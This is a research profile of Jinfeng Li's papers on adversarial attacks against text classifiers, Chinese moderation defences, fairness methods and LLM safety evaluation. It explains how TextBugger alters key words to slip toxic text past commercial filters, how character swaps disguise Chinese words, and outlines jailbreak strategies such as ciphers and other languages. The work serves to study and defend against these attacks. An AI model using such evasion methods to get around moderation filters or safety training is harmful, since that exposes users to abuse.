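# Jinfeng Li: from adversarial text research at Zhejiang University to language model safety at Alibaba

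## What the public record shows about Li's career

Jinfeng Li is a machine learning security researcher who publishes from Alibaba Group, the Chinese internet company. As a master's student at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, he studied attacks on text classifiers, the models that assign a label such as "toxic" or "not toxic" to a text. His later papers are about the safety of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write answers to prompts. His career is of interest because he moved from testing text filters to testing LLMs in the same years that internet companies, which already screened what people posted, had to start screening what their own models wrote. Li did all of this work with co-authors, so his place in each author list matters as well as the titles.

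Adversarial text is text altered slightly so that a model misjudges it while a person still reads the same meaning. In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) give the example of "idi0t", which a reader still recognizes as an insult but a toxic-comment filter may let through. Formally, if *y* is the correct label of a text and *F* is the classifier, the attacker looks for an altered text *x′* such that *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. In a white-box test, the tester can see inside the model, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the outputs and has to work out which words matter from how the model's confidence changes after each edit.

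A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make an LLM give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. In *S-Eval*, a safety test for LLMs, Yuan and colleagues (2024), with Li as second author, distinguish two ways a jailbreak can succeed. Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Others put the request in a form that the safety training never covered, such as another language or a cipher.

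A guardrail model is a separate model that screens prompts before a deployed LLM answers them, or screens the answers afterwards. According to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guardrail paper Li co-authored, most existing guardrails sort text into a fixed set of risk categories. That makes them text classifiers, the kind of model Li attacked as a student.

### From Zhejiang University to Alibaba Group

On 13 December 2018, Tianyu Du, a fellow student, posted the preprint of Li's *TextBugger* (2018), an attack on text classifiers, including commercial ones. When Li, Ji and colleagues published it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2019, Li's only affiliation was Zhejiang University. The symposium's poster list (NDSS, 2019) also includes SirenAttack, which has Li as third author and applies the same kind of attack to audio.

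Li was an MSc candidate in the university's College of Computer Science and Technology in 2019, according to the author note on the last page of *Survey on Techniques, Applications and Security of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2019). The paper reviews methods for explaining why a model decides as it does. The note lists his main interests as "big data driven security, AI security and deep learning interpretability". The Chinese *Journal of Computer Research and Development* received the manuscript in June 2019 and a revision in August, and published the article in October, so the note may describe his position that summer rather than at publication.

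Alibaba first appears beside Li's name in August 2020, on a paper presented at the USENIX Security Symposium. TextShield describes a defence for Chinese-language text classifiers and lists Li under both Zhejiang University and Alibaba Group, though the contact address is still at the university. Li and colleagues wrote that they were integrating the defence into Alibaba GreenNet, the company's platform for detecting toxic content.

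He continued to publish with the university group after that. *机器学习模型安全与隐私研究综述* (Ji, Du and colleagues, 2021), a review of the security and privacy of machine learning models, came out in January 2021 with Li as third of five authors. S-Eval, which came out as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025, no longer lists the university in his byline, which reads "Alibaba Group, Hangzhou". The guardrail paper followed in January 2026.

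None of these documents gives the date of his master's degree or the date and terms of his move to Alibaba. His double affiliation in 2020 is equally consistent with his being a student intern or a new employee whose thesis work was only then being published. The documents do show that he was a student in 2019, had a tie to Alibaba by August 2020, and listed only Alibaba as his affiliation in S-Eval.

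His job title is also unclear, since the bylines of TextShield and S-Eval list employers but not positions or departments. No byline here names Alibaba's security department, though his interests make it a natural guess. The closest thing to a unit name is "Alibaba-AAIG", the collective signature on the title page of *YuFeng-XGuard*.

### One name, several researchers

This account assumes that the Jinfeng Li on each byline is the same man, which is worth checking because the name is common. The bibliography site CSAuthors mixes several people's papers on its *Jinfeng Li* page. TextBugger and S-Eval appear there alongside research on liquid crystal phase shifters for 60 GHz radio, bounds on graph colouring, and 2009 work on pressure sensors, which came a decade before Li's master's studies.

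Papers closer to his field are harder to set aside. The same page lists *Deep Entity Matching with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2020), which belongs to a run of database research on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and *Zipper Stack* (2020), from a series on protecting the return addresses of running programs. Someone sorting by subject could credit Li with the first because it uses language models and with the second because it is computer security. Addresses, affiliations and co-authors are better guides here than subject.

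The evidence for Li's student years is direct. The 2019 survey and TextShield give the same university email address for Li. TextBugger lists a Jinfeng Li at the same university, and its other authors include Shouling Ji, Tianyu Du and Bo Li, who are Jinfeng Li's only co-authors on the survey.

The main evidence for Li's move to Alibaba is his double affiliation in TextShield, and a 2021 paper, *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation*, supports it. Li wrote the paper with Du and Ji from his university years and Xiangyu Liu, Rong Zhang and Hui Xue from his Alibaba years. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it under *Hui Xue 0001*, the page of an Alibaba researcher. Hui Xue is also a common name, but dblp separates at least seven people who share it, so looking Li up through this page is safer than searching for his own name.

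| Year | Paper | Li's place | Co-authors from the student years | Co-authors from the Alibaba years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | TextBugger | 1st of 5 | Ji, Du, Bo Li, Ting Wang | |
| 2019 | SirenAttack (poster) | 3rd of 6 | Ji, Du, Ting Wang | |
| 2019 | Interpretability survey | 2nd of 4 | Ji, Du, Bo Li | |
| 2020 | TextShield | 1st of 7, jointly with Du | Ji, Du, Ting Wang | Zhang |
| 2021 | Security and privacy survey | 3rd of 5 | Ji, Du, Bo Li | |
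| 2021 | Enhancing Model Robustness | 1st of 6 | Ji, Du | Liu, Zhang, Xue |
| 2021 | QAIR | 2nd of 8 | | Chen, Xue |
| 2022 | RoChBert | 2nd of 9 | | Liu, Zhang, Xue |
| 2023 | FairRec | 2nd of 8 | | Liu, Zhang, Xue |
| 2024 | fairBERTs | 1st of 6 | | Chen, Liu, Huang, Zhang, Xue |
| 2024 | S-Eval | 2nd of 12 | | Chen, Huang, Xue |
| 2026 | YuFeng-XGuard | 4th of 15 | | Chen, Huang, Xue |

For QAIR, RoChBert, FairRec and fairBERTs, dblp lists names without employers, so the identification depends on shared co-authors. This is weaker evidence than a listed address, but it would mislead only if a second Jinfeng Li had worked with the same small circle at the same time. QAIR, on attacks against image search, has the weakest connection, through Yuefeng Chen and Hui Xue only. FairRec has an additional connection because two of its authors, Jingyi Wang and Dongxia Wang, worked with Li again on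 S-Eval, where both give Zhejiang University as their affiliation. Li therefore kept some contact with his old university even in his later Alibaba papers, through people outside the original group.

### Colleagues at the university and at the company

Shouling Ji was the senior figure in Li's student years. The 2019 author note lists him as a "ZJU 100-Young Professor" at Zhejiang University who also held a research post at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He is now a Qiushi Distinguished Professor at Zhejiang, with an adjunct post at Georgia Tech, according to the university's *Shouling Ji*. Ji directs the NESA Lab, which studies network system security and privacy. Its four research areas include data-driven security and AI security, two of the three interests Li gave in 2019. Ji was also the corresponding author of TextShield. This record is consistent with Ji having supervised Li,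 though the author note does not name a supervisor for Li.

Tianyu Du was a doctoral candidate in the same college, with nearly the same interests. She was joint first author of TextShield and led SirenAttack. The other two regular co-authors worked in the United States. Bo Li, whose interests include machine learning, privacy and game theory, was at the University of California, Berkeley, at the time of TextBugger and was an assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign by the 2019 survey. Ting Wang moved from Lehigh University to Pennsylvania State University between TextBugger and TextShield.

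Hui Xue of Alibaba is on every joint paper from *Enhancing Model Robustness* to YuFeng-XGuard. Xue is the last author on QAIR, FairRec and fairBERTs, which in computer science is usually the senior author's position. Xue is listed at Alibaba's Beijing office in dblp, but in Hangzhou by Yuan and colleagues. Rong Zhang was the first of these Alibaba researchers to publish with Li, on TextShield, and co-wrote four more papers with Li up to 2024. Xiangyu Liu is on the same four.

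From 2024, Li's regular co-authors are Yuefeng Chen and Longtao Huang, both at Alibaba in Hangzhou. Chen's other papers with Xue are mostly about attacking image models and making them more robust, while Huang's are more often about language. Li's co-authors changed gradually as the subject of the research shifted to LLMs. fairBERTs, published in 2024, has six authors: Li and these five colleagues.

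TextShield lists a second affiliation for Li's professor, Ji, with the Alibaba-Zhejiang University Joint Research Institute of Frontier Technologies, which the company and the university share. Ji therefore had a formal link to Alibaba in the same paper in which Li first appears with the company. Li may plausibly have moved to Alibaba through the institute, but the byline does not establish this, because it lists the institute only for Ji and gives Li's second affiliation as Alibaba Group itself.

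## Attacking and defending text classifiers, 2018 to 2020

In January 2018, before Li's first attack paper came out, he and Tianyu Du published an essay on machine learning security on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A survey Li later co-wrote cites the essay. The two Chinese-language surveys led by Shouling Ji present the group's views at greater length.

In the 2021 survey, Ji and colleagues located threats at the levels of the data, the model and the application. They divided security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, as computer security has long done. A machine learning system has confidentiality if outsiders cannot obtain its private information, such as the training data or the model's parameters. It has integrity if nobody can make it give wrong outputs, and availability if legitimate users can keep using it. A disguised insult that gets past a toxicity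 filter breaches integrity, because the filter gives it the wrong label but keeps running and leaks nothing. TextBugger, TextShield and the audio study SirenAttack all concern integrity.

In the 2019 survey, Ji and colleagues argued that explanation methods are necessary for security because ordinary testing misses any fault that the training and test data share. One of their examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Every wolf photograph in its training and test data had snow, so the classifier scored well but would call a husky in snow a wolf. An explanation method that highlights the pixels behind a decision exposes the mistake. They also proposed using explanations to detect attacks. An attack changes which parts of the input the model relies on, so the explanation for an altered input should differ from the one for the original.

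Attackers can also use methods for explaining a model's decisions. One common method is to remove a feature of the input and measure how much the model's output changes. TextBugger chooses which words to alter this way, and Ji and colleagues cite it as an example.

Explanation methods are also open to attack. The survey describes work by Ghorbani and colleagues, who looked for a small change *δ* to an input *x* that maximizes *D*(*I*(*x*), *I*(*x* + *δ*)), the difference between the explanations *I* before and after, while the model's decision stays the same. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the decision and left the explanation intact, which would defeat a detector that compares explanations. Ji and colleagues argued that both attacks are possible because most explanation methods only approximate the model, which leaves a gap that an attacker can use. They called for exact methods, which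 at the time existed only for one family of relatively simple networks.

### TextBugger

An attacker can change the pixels of an image so slightly that nobody notices, but readers can see a changed letter in a text, and changing a single word may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Li and his four co-authors therefore required an altered text *x′* to change the classifier's label while satisfying *S*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *ε*, where *S* measures how close its meaning is to that of the original *x*. To compute *S*, they used a language model to turn each text into a vector and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They set *ε* at 0.8.

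The attack concentrates on the words that matter most to the classifier. In the black-box setting, the importance of a word *w* is

*C*(*w*) = *F<sub>y</sub>*(text) − *F<sub>y</sub>*(text without *w*),

where *F<sub>y</sub>* is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident that a film review is negative. If its confidence falls to 60% without the word "terrible" and to 98% without the word "movie", then "terrible" scores 0.39 and "movie" scores 0.01. TextBugger alters the highest-scoring words first, with small misspellings or words of similar meaning, until the label changes or the similarity falls below the limit. In the white-box setting, the tester can calculate the importance of every word directly from the model's gradients. Misspellings work because many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the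 same "unknown" word, so a misspelled insult lost its meaning for the model.

Li and his co-authors used three datasets: 50,000 long film reviews from IMDB, 10,662 short review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, and about 25,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, from a Kaggle competition on toxic language. They began with white-box attacks on three of their own models. Against the simplest, a logistic regression trained on IMDB, TextBugger succeeded 95.2% of the time and changed 4.9% of the words. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded only 2.7% of the time, so the ranking of words accounts for much of TextBugger's success.

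The black-box tests targeted fifteen models, ten for sentiment and five for toxic content. They included services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and several suppliers appear twice. Li's group trained two of the toxicity models itself with IBM's and Facebook's tools. The abstract highlights Amazon's Comprehend service, where the attack on IMDB reviews had a 100% success rate, took 4.61 seconds and preserved 97% semantic similarity. It changed 1.2% of the words, or two to three words in a review of average length. Comprehend was an easy target in one respect, because it misclassified about a quarter of the unaltered reviews.

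The attack was less successful against toxicity filters. It succeeded 60.1% of the time against Google's Perspective, a service for scoring toxic comments, and 82.1% of the time against ParallelDots. Against Aylien's offensive-language detector it succeeded 68.4% of the time, but only by changing 32% of the words, which is more than a slight alteration. An earlier attack, DeepWordBug, did worse on all fifteen targets. Li and his co-authors reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version, so these results apply to the services as they were around 2018.

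Fooling a classifier with an altered text proves little if the text no longer means the same thing to people. Li's group therefore showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to judge each text's sentiment or toxicity. The workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They also marked anything that looked wrong, and found 30.1% of the inserted changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. These results are good evidence that the changes preserved the sentiment or toxicity, but weaker evidence that they preserved the rest of the meaning, because nobody asked the workers whether two versions of a text meant the same thing.

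The group also tried two defences. The first ran a commercial spelling checker over the text before classification:

| Target, on IMDB reviews | Accuracy on unaltered text | Attack success | Attack success after spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 100.0% | 20.8% |
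| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 21.1% |

These figures overstate how well the spelling checker works as a defense, because the attacker did not adapt to it. A checker detects and repairs misspellings, so it corrected fewer than 10% of the substitutes that were correctly spelled words.

The second defence, adversarial training, adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Adding 2,000 such texts reduced the attack's success rate against one neural network on IMDB from about 87% to 11.6%, but also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90.7% to 88.6%. Li and his co-authors noted that the defender must know the attack and have enough examples of it, and that attackers do not usually publish their methods or examples.

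Keeping a classifier secret offered only partial protection. IMDB reviews altered to fool one of the group's own models also fooled other models and services between 14.5% and 31.4% of the time. An attacker could therefore prepare texts using their own model and send a service only the finished versions, which helps when the service limits free queries.

### TextShield and the problem of Chinese

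Li and colleagues gave three reasons why both defences are harder to apply in Chinese. Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, most of which carry meaning on their own, so changing one can alter a whole sentence. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a spelling checker must work out where each word begins and ends before it can detect a wrong character. And people disguise Chinese words in so many ways that a model trained on some disguises is likely to miss others.

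The paper gives the example 洁身自好,远离赌博, "keep your nose clean, keep away from gambling". An attacker can replace the two characters for gambling, 赌博, with 堵搏. The first replacement, 堵, means "to block", but it has the same right-hand part as 赌 and the same pronunciation, *dǔ*. The second pair also look alike and are both pronounced *bó*. A Chinese reader notices the change but still understands "gambling", while a classifier that treats each character only as a separate symbol no longer recognizes the word.

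TextShield first tries to restore the original text by translating altered Chinese into ordinary Chinese. The translation model reads the whole sentence and writes out, one character at a time, the version that is most probable given the altered one. For example, 赌博 ("gambling") is far more likely than 堵搏 to follow "keep away from". Li and colleagues trained the model on 2 million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task, half of them made from film comments on the Chinese site Douban.

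The classifier then receives three descriptions of every character in the restored text. The first represents its meaning, learned from the characters that usually appear near it. The second represents its shape, which a small image-recognition network extracts from a picture 24 pixels square. The third represents its pronunciation, learned from its spelling in Pinyin, the standard romanization. If the translation model leaves 堵 in place, the first description reflects the meaning "block", but the shape is still close to that of 赌 and the pronunciation is the same. Li and colleagues tried joining the three descriptions at the start and processing each separately before joining them, and neither method was always best.

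Li and colleagues write in the abstract that TextShield can be used with any Chinese text classifier without retraining. This is true of the translation model, which processes text before the classifier does, but less clearly true of the descriptions of shape, because the group trained the network that produces them together with the classifier.

### TextShield's results

Li and colleagues built their own classifiers to detect abuse and pornography, using 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal posts for each task. On unaltered text, the full defence lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The best version for TextCNN, one of the two network types, kept accuracy at 88% on abuse and lowered it from 90% to 89% on pornography. Li and colleagues report a loss of under 2% from the three descriptions alone, but their table shows one case where accuracy fell from 88% to 85%.

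For the most realistic test, the group collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic social media posts in which users had disguised words, and checked by hand that each contained at least one. On posts with a single disguised word, the undefended TextCNN caught 48.8% of the abusive ones and 49.6% of the pornographic ones. A version with the full defence caught 92.2% and 94.4%. Two existing Chinese spelling correctors, Pycorrector and Baidu's TextCorrector, barely helped with abuse, with the better one reaching 49.8%. Because every post in this test was toxic, a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so these figures are meaningful only alongside the accuracy on ordinary text.

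Most of the gain came from the translation model, which on its own raised detection of the abusive posts to 85.7%. The three descriptions alone reached at most 79.0%, but they helped make up for one of the translation model's weaknesses. The translation model repaired more than 60% of the disguises that insert a stray character, but fewer than 20% of the sound-alike swaps in abusive posts. The classifier could often still label a post with an unrepaired swap correctly, because it also used the pronunciation.

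For the adversarial tests, Li and colleagues adapted TextBugger to Chinese and let it query the classifier and the defence together, as a real attacker would have to. The attack could make up to four changes, and the altered text had to keep a similarity of at least 0.75. They ran it against four commercial services as well:

| System | Accuracy, abuse | Attack success, abuse | Accuracy, pornography | Attack success, pornography |
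|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% | 88.8% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Netease Yidun | 80.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| TextCNN with TextShield | 88.0% | 21.9% | 89.0% | 23.6% |

In abuse detection, 86.0% of the attacks fooled the same TextCNN without TextShield, about the same rate as for the commercial services. Of the four services, Alibaba's GreenNet was the hardest to fool on abuse, with 86.8% of attacks succeeding, but the second easiest on pornography. Baidu's service was the most accurate on pornography but also the easiest to fool there, so high accuracy on ordinary text was not a reliable sign of robustness.

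The comparison was biased towards TextShield in two ways. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on posts from the same collections they used for testing, whereas the commercial services had to handle posts from any source. They also trained the translation model on pairs made with the same kinds of alteration as the attack. The test on real posts partly addresses the second problem, because people had invented those disguises independently. Over 98% of the real disguises the group examined belonged to one of the six kinds it had prepared for, which supports its choice of attack but does not show how well TextShield would handle a new kind. Li returned to the robustness of Chinese classifiers in his later work at Alibaba.

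### How far attack success rates can be trusted

An attack can show that a classifier is vulnerable by producing a text it gets wrong, but failing to find such a text doesn't prove that none exists. The 21.9% in the table is the success rate of one method that was allowed four changes, and a better method might have succeeded in some of the other 78.1% of cases. Li and colleagues did not test TextShield against an attacker with white-box access, and left that for future work.

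The success rates also depend on the limits placed on the attack. When the group raised the number of permitted changes from one to five, attack success rose quickly against the undefended models and slowly against those with TextShield, where it stayed below 30%. The ranking of the models therefore stayed the same. Comparing scores between the two papers is riskier because TextBugger required a similarity of 0.8 and TextShield 0.75, and the two used different models to measure it.

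The similarity measure may itself be unreliable. While designing TextBugger, Li and his co-authors found that some word models place "worst" and "better" close together because the two words occur in similar sentences, so they chose a different model. A measure with the same flaw could rate an altered text as similar to the original even if it meant the opposite. The attack would then count as a success, although the classifier was right to change its answer. The reading study is the best protection against this error in either paper.

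In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023), Yangyi Chen and co-authors, including Li's Alibaba colleagues Longtao Huang and Hui Xue, argued that attack-based tests of robustness often covered too few kinds of alteration, followed impractical procedures and counted invalid texts as successful attacks. They proposed choosing attacks according to the ability being tested and using the degree of alteration to control whether a text is still valid.

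The second complaint applies to both of Li's papers. TextBugger needs the classifier's confidence after each edit, and it sent GreenNet about 40 queries for every abusive text that got through. A programmer with a paid account can do that, but someone posting a comment usually learns only whether the comment stayed up. The attack scores are therefore better evidence of weaknesses in the models than of how much abuse was getting past moderators. TextShield's 4,000 real posts come closer to showing how much got past.

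Researchers kept using TextBugger as a standard test. In 2020 John Morris and colleagues included it in TextAttack, an open-source library that breaks published attacks into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of altering text and a search method. Researchers could then run Li's attack on their own models and change how similar the altered text had to be to the original, without changing the rest of the attack.

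## Robustness and fairness research at Alibaba, 2021 to 2025

In February 2021, half a year after TextShield, Li published another defence for Chinese text classifiers, *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021). This time Alibaba was his only affiliation, and the paper lists his company email address. The same address appears on RoChBert, FairRec and fairBERTs, which confirms that they are by the same Li.

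### A map of confusable characters

The 2021 defence, AdvGraph, gives the classifier advance knowledge of which characters people are likely to swap, and does not use TextShield's translation model. Li and colleagues built a graph of 3,000 common characters, linking any two that look or sound alike. Two characters count as sounding alike if their Pinyin spellings are the same or differ by one missing letter. To find characters that look alike, the group trained a small image-recognition network on 10,000 hand-labelled examples and linked each character to the ten it most resembled.

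A standard method called node2vec then turns each character's place in the graph into a vector, or list of numbers. Characters with similar neighbours get similar vectors even if no link joins them directly. This helps because spammers also substitute characters that the graph does not link to the originals. For example, they often write 崴 for 微. The classifier receives the graph vector alongside the usual one for meaning.

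Li and colleagues tested AdvGraph on film comments and on 100,000 user comments from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, half of them spam advertisements. They also collected 1,000 real spam advertisements with disguised words. TextCNN caught 63.0% of these with no defence, 75.8% with a spelling corrector and 91.6% with AdvGraph. Accuracy on the ordinary Taobao test stayed at 92.8%. The group then let TextBugger query the classifier and the defence together. TextBugger's success rate against a second type of network, BiLSTM, fell from about 76% to about 40% with AdvGraph, but only to between 72% and 74% with the spelling corrector. Li and colleagues did not compare AdvGraph with TextShield, so it is unclear how much protection AdvGraph lost by dropping the translation model.

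### RoChBert

AdvGraph protected relatively small networks, but many developers were by then using pre-trained models such as BERT. These models learn general patterns from a very large body of text, and developers then fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples of one task. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) added the character graph during fine-tuning, so developers did not have to repeat the expensive pre-training. Li and Zihan Zhang of Tsinghua University contributed equally to the paper.

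Zhang and colleagues first improved the graph by comparing characters' images and also their stroke codes, which record each type of pen stroke as a digit. AdvGraph's image network compared whole characters, so it missed pairs such as 微 and 薇, whose shared part is in a different position in each. A long run of matching digits in the stroke codes reveals a shared part wherever it is. The new graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 links.

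During fine-tuning, BERT produces a vector for each character that reflects its meaning in the sentence, and the graph supplies a second vector that reflects its shape and sound. Zhang and colleagues froze the graph vectors so that training could not overwrite them. A small network condenses the graph vectors into one vector for the whole text and attaches a copy to each of BERT's vectors. Another layer then combines the two kinds of information before classification. A writer might replace 博彩, "gambling", with 菠菜, "spinach", which sounds the same apart from the tones. BERT's vectors may suggest a vegetable, but the graph vectors link the new characters to the original ones.

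Zhang and colleagues also changed the training data. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the finished text from each attack, but they kept the intermediate versions as well, which the model still labels correctly, though with less confidence. Each attack then yields several training examples, and in one test they had to attack only 17% to 25% of the training texts.

They evaluated RoChBert on four BERT-type models, four datasets and three attacks. According to the abstract, the defence lowered attack success by 59.43 percentage points when the attacker could change any amount of text, and by 39.33 points when changes were limited to 20% of the text. Both figures come from one of the 48 combinations, TextBugger against one model on film comments, where the success rate of unlimited attacks fell from 99.8% to 40.4%. The largest fall was on news articles, from 81.2% to 5.5%. In another news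 test, the success rate of unlimited attacks rose slightly, from 73.8% to 76.6%, but the attacker had to change 64% of the text on average instead of 35%.

According to the abstract, RoChBert also does not lose accuracy on unaltered text. This is roughly true for reviews and news, where accuracy never fell by much more than a point. On the fourth dataset, where the task is to classify how the meanings of two sentences relate, accuracy fell in ten of twelve cases, by up to 4.2 points.

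Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on TextBugger's altered texts and tested it with a different attack, PWWS. On film comments, PWWS succeeded 27.3% of the time under the 20% limit, compared with 61.1% against the undefended model. However, both attacks swapped characters for others that looked or sounded similar and differed only in how they selected words to alter, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of disguise. The group left synonyms, split characters and inserted symbols for later work.

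A further experiment raises doubts about the mixing layers. When the group simply joined the graph vectors to BERT's and used the new training data, TextBugger succeeded 19.4% of the time under the 20% limit, compared with 29.2% against the full RoChBert. The full RoChBert was much better only when the attacker could make unlimited changes, which are the most likely to make a text unreadable.

### Cert-RNN and proofs of robustness

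All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) instead offers a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Li is fifth of the ten authors. This is almost certainly the same Li, since the others include Du, Ji and Ting Wang from his student years.

For an input *x* and a limit *ε*, the proof guarantees that *F*(*x′*) = *F*(*x*) for every *x′* within *ε* of *x*. Du and colleagues enclose all the permitted inputs in one geometric shape, a zonotope, and calculate how each step of the network transforms it. Where an exact calculation is too difficult, they use a slightly larger shape that is certain to contain the true result. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, no permitted alteration can change the answer. Because the shapes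 are larger than necessary, the method sometimes fails to certify an input that is safe.

Cert-RNN applies to recurrent neural networks, which read their input one step at a time. It certified limits 1.86 times as large on average as those from an earlier method, POPQORN, on one network that recognizes handwritten digits. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a later zonotope method that certified still larger limits on long sentences.

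For text, the guarantee covers small numerical changes to the vectors that represent words. Replacing a word with a misspelling or a synonym can move its vector further than *ε*, so Cert-RNN does not prove that a toxicity filter can withstand TextBugger. Du and colleagues listed word substitution as a possible extension. The group also used Cert-RNN's calculations to train more robust networks. According to *RNN-Guard* (2023), this approach can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

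Li also co-wrote QAIR, a 2021 study of image search. The *Jinfeng Li* page lists a paper on backdoors in pre-trained models from the same conference as Cert-RNN.

### Finding the users a recommender serves worst

Li's next papers were about fairness. A recommender system predicts how likely each user is to click on each item and shows the items with the highest predictions. It can be accurate on average and still serve some groups badly, especially groups defined by several attributes at once, such as 30-year-old male doctors. Guo and colleagues (2023), in *FairRec*, with Li as second author, developed a way to find such groups. They defined unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups:

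*UF* = max<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> |*M*(*G<sub>i</sub>*) − *M*(*G<sub>j</sub>*)|,

where *M*(*G*) is the average quality of the recommendations that group *G* receives. Quality can mean accuracy, variety, or how well the popularity of the recommended items matches what the user usually chooses. One of the accuracy measures gives a user 1 point if the item they went on to choose was at the top of the list, ½ if it was second, and so on.

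A large service may have millions of possible groups, too many to check one by one. FairRec uses particle swarm optimization, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. Each "particle" is a group, written as a point such as (0, 30, 9) for gender, age and occupation. One swarm searches for the best-served group and another for the worst-served. At each step, a particle moves towards the most extreme group it has found and the most extreme group any particle has found, with some random movement so that it doesn't get stuck. Guo and colleagues started the particles where the real users were concentrated, because many combinations of attributes match no users.

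They tested four recommender models on four public datasets and compared FairRec with Themis, which checks every group. The times below are for one of the models, Wide&Deep:

| Dataset | Users | Possible groups | Average share of the true gap found | Time, Themis | Time, FairRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 6,040 | 294 | 95.3% | 141 s | 87 s |
| LFM360K (music) | 260,000 | 53,058 | 97.4% | 16,276 s | 2,121 s |
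| BlackFriday (shopping) | 5,889 | 8,820 | 92.4% | 174 s | 79 s |
| Amazon (electronics) | 175,878 | 1,000 | 92.8% | 1,270 s | 784 s |

FairRec saved the most time on the music data, taking 35 minutes instead of four and a half hours. A third method, TestSGD, saves time by ignoring small groups. On the Amazon data, it found a larger gap than FairRec did in nine of twenty tests, but took more than twice as long.

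Some of the gaps may be partly due to chance. BlackFriday has fewer users than possible groups, so its most extreme groups may contain only a few people. Which model is fairest can also depend on the measure of accuracy. On MovieLens, DeepFM was the fairest of the four models by one measure and the least fair by another.

Guo and colleagues then reordered the recommendations for the worst-served tenth of groups. With the Wide&Deep model on MovieLens data, these groups' ranking scores, which measure how high the chosen item appears, rose by 88%. Alibaba helped to fund the work, and the acknowledgements name the Research Center of Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance. That name may be the source of the initials in "Alibaba-AAIG", the signature on the later guardrail paper.

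Li returned to recommenders as fifth of six authors on *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* by Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025), which gives the same company email address for him. The paper is about fairness to items. In a simulation with data from Steam, the online games shop, items added after the start accounted for 51% of users' choices by the fifth round, but two standard recommenders hardly ever showed them. Users can click only on what they see, so the system collects little data about new items and continues to show them rarely. The paper proposes FairAgent, which learns from rewards for showing new items, matching each user's past mix of old and new items, and recommending accurately.

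### Hiding gender inside a language model

Li returned to text classifiers in *fairBERTs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), as first author with five Alibaba colleagues. In one example, they replaced "Muslim" with "Christian" in a sentence, and a publicly available toxicity classifier's estimate that the sentence was toxic fell fourfold. Removing such words is not enough, because other words can reveal the same information. A first name, for instance, often indicates gender.

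The group therefore changed the model's internal representation of the text. BERT summarizes each text as a vector *h*, which the classifier uses to choose a label. In fairBERTs, a second network, the generator, adds a change *δ* to *h*. A third network, the discriminator, predicts the gender associated with the text from *h* + *δ*. The generator learns to make the discriminator fail while the classifier still chooses the correct label. In effect, this is an adversarial attack on the discriminator, meant to protect people from biased decisions. Li and colleagues also trained on copies of the texts that kept the same labels but swapped the gender words, such as "female" for "male".

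Their main test used online comments that mentioned men or women. The training data were heavily skewed, with 3,482 toxic comments about women and 518 about men, while the test data were balanced. The results for BERT were:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups in share labelled toxic | Same label after swapping gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 93.3% | 6.7 points | 84.8% |
| Counterfactual logit pairing, an earlier method | 89.1% | 1.6 points | 98.9% |
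| fairBERTs without swapped texts | 92.9% | 2.3 points | 89.8% |
| fairBERTs | 90.7% | 0.9 points | 99.8% |

The full version lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy here, although Li and colleagues describe the method as fair "without compromising model accuracy". Leaving out the swapped texts avoided most of that loss but made the answers less consistent when the gender words changed. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, where ordinary BERT was already 99.2% accurate and much less biased, fairBERTs slightly improved both accuracy and fairness.

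The evidence that the method erases gender is weaker than the evidence that it makes decisions fairer. Li and colleagues plotted the altered vectors in two dimensions, and the points for men and women no longer formed separate clusters. They did not train a new network to recover gender from the altered vectors, a harder test than fooling the discriminator that the generator was trained against.

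### What connects the projects

None of these papers explains why Li moved between subjects, so any common thread is an inference from the work itself. The clearest is the automated search for a model's failures. TextBugger searches for a small edit that changes a label, and FairRec searches for the two groups with the largest gap in service. RoChBert uses the failures an attack finds as training data. Cert-RNN fits less well, because it tries to prove that no failure exists.

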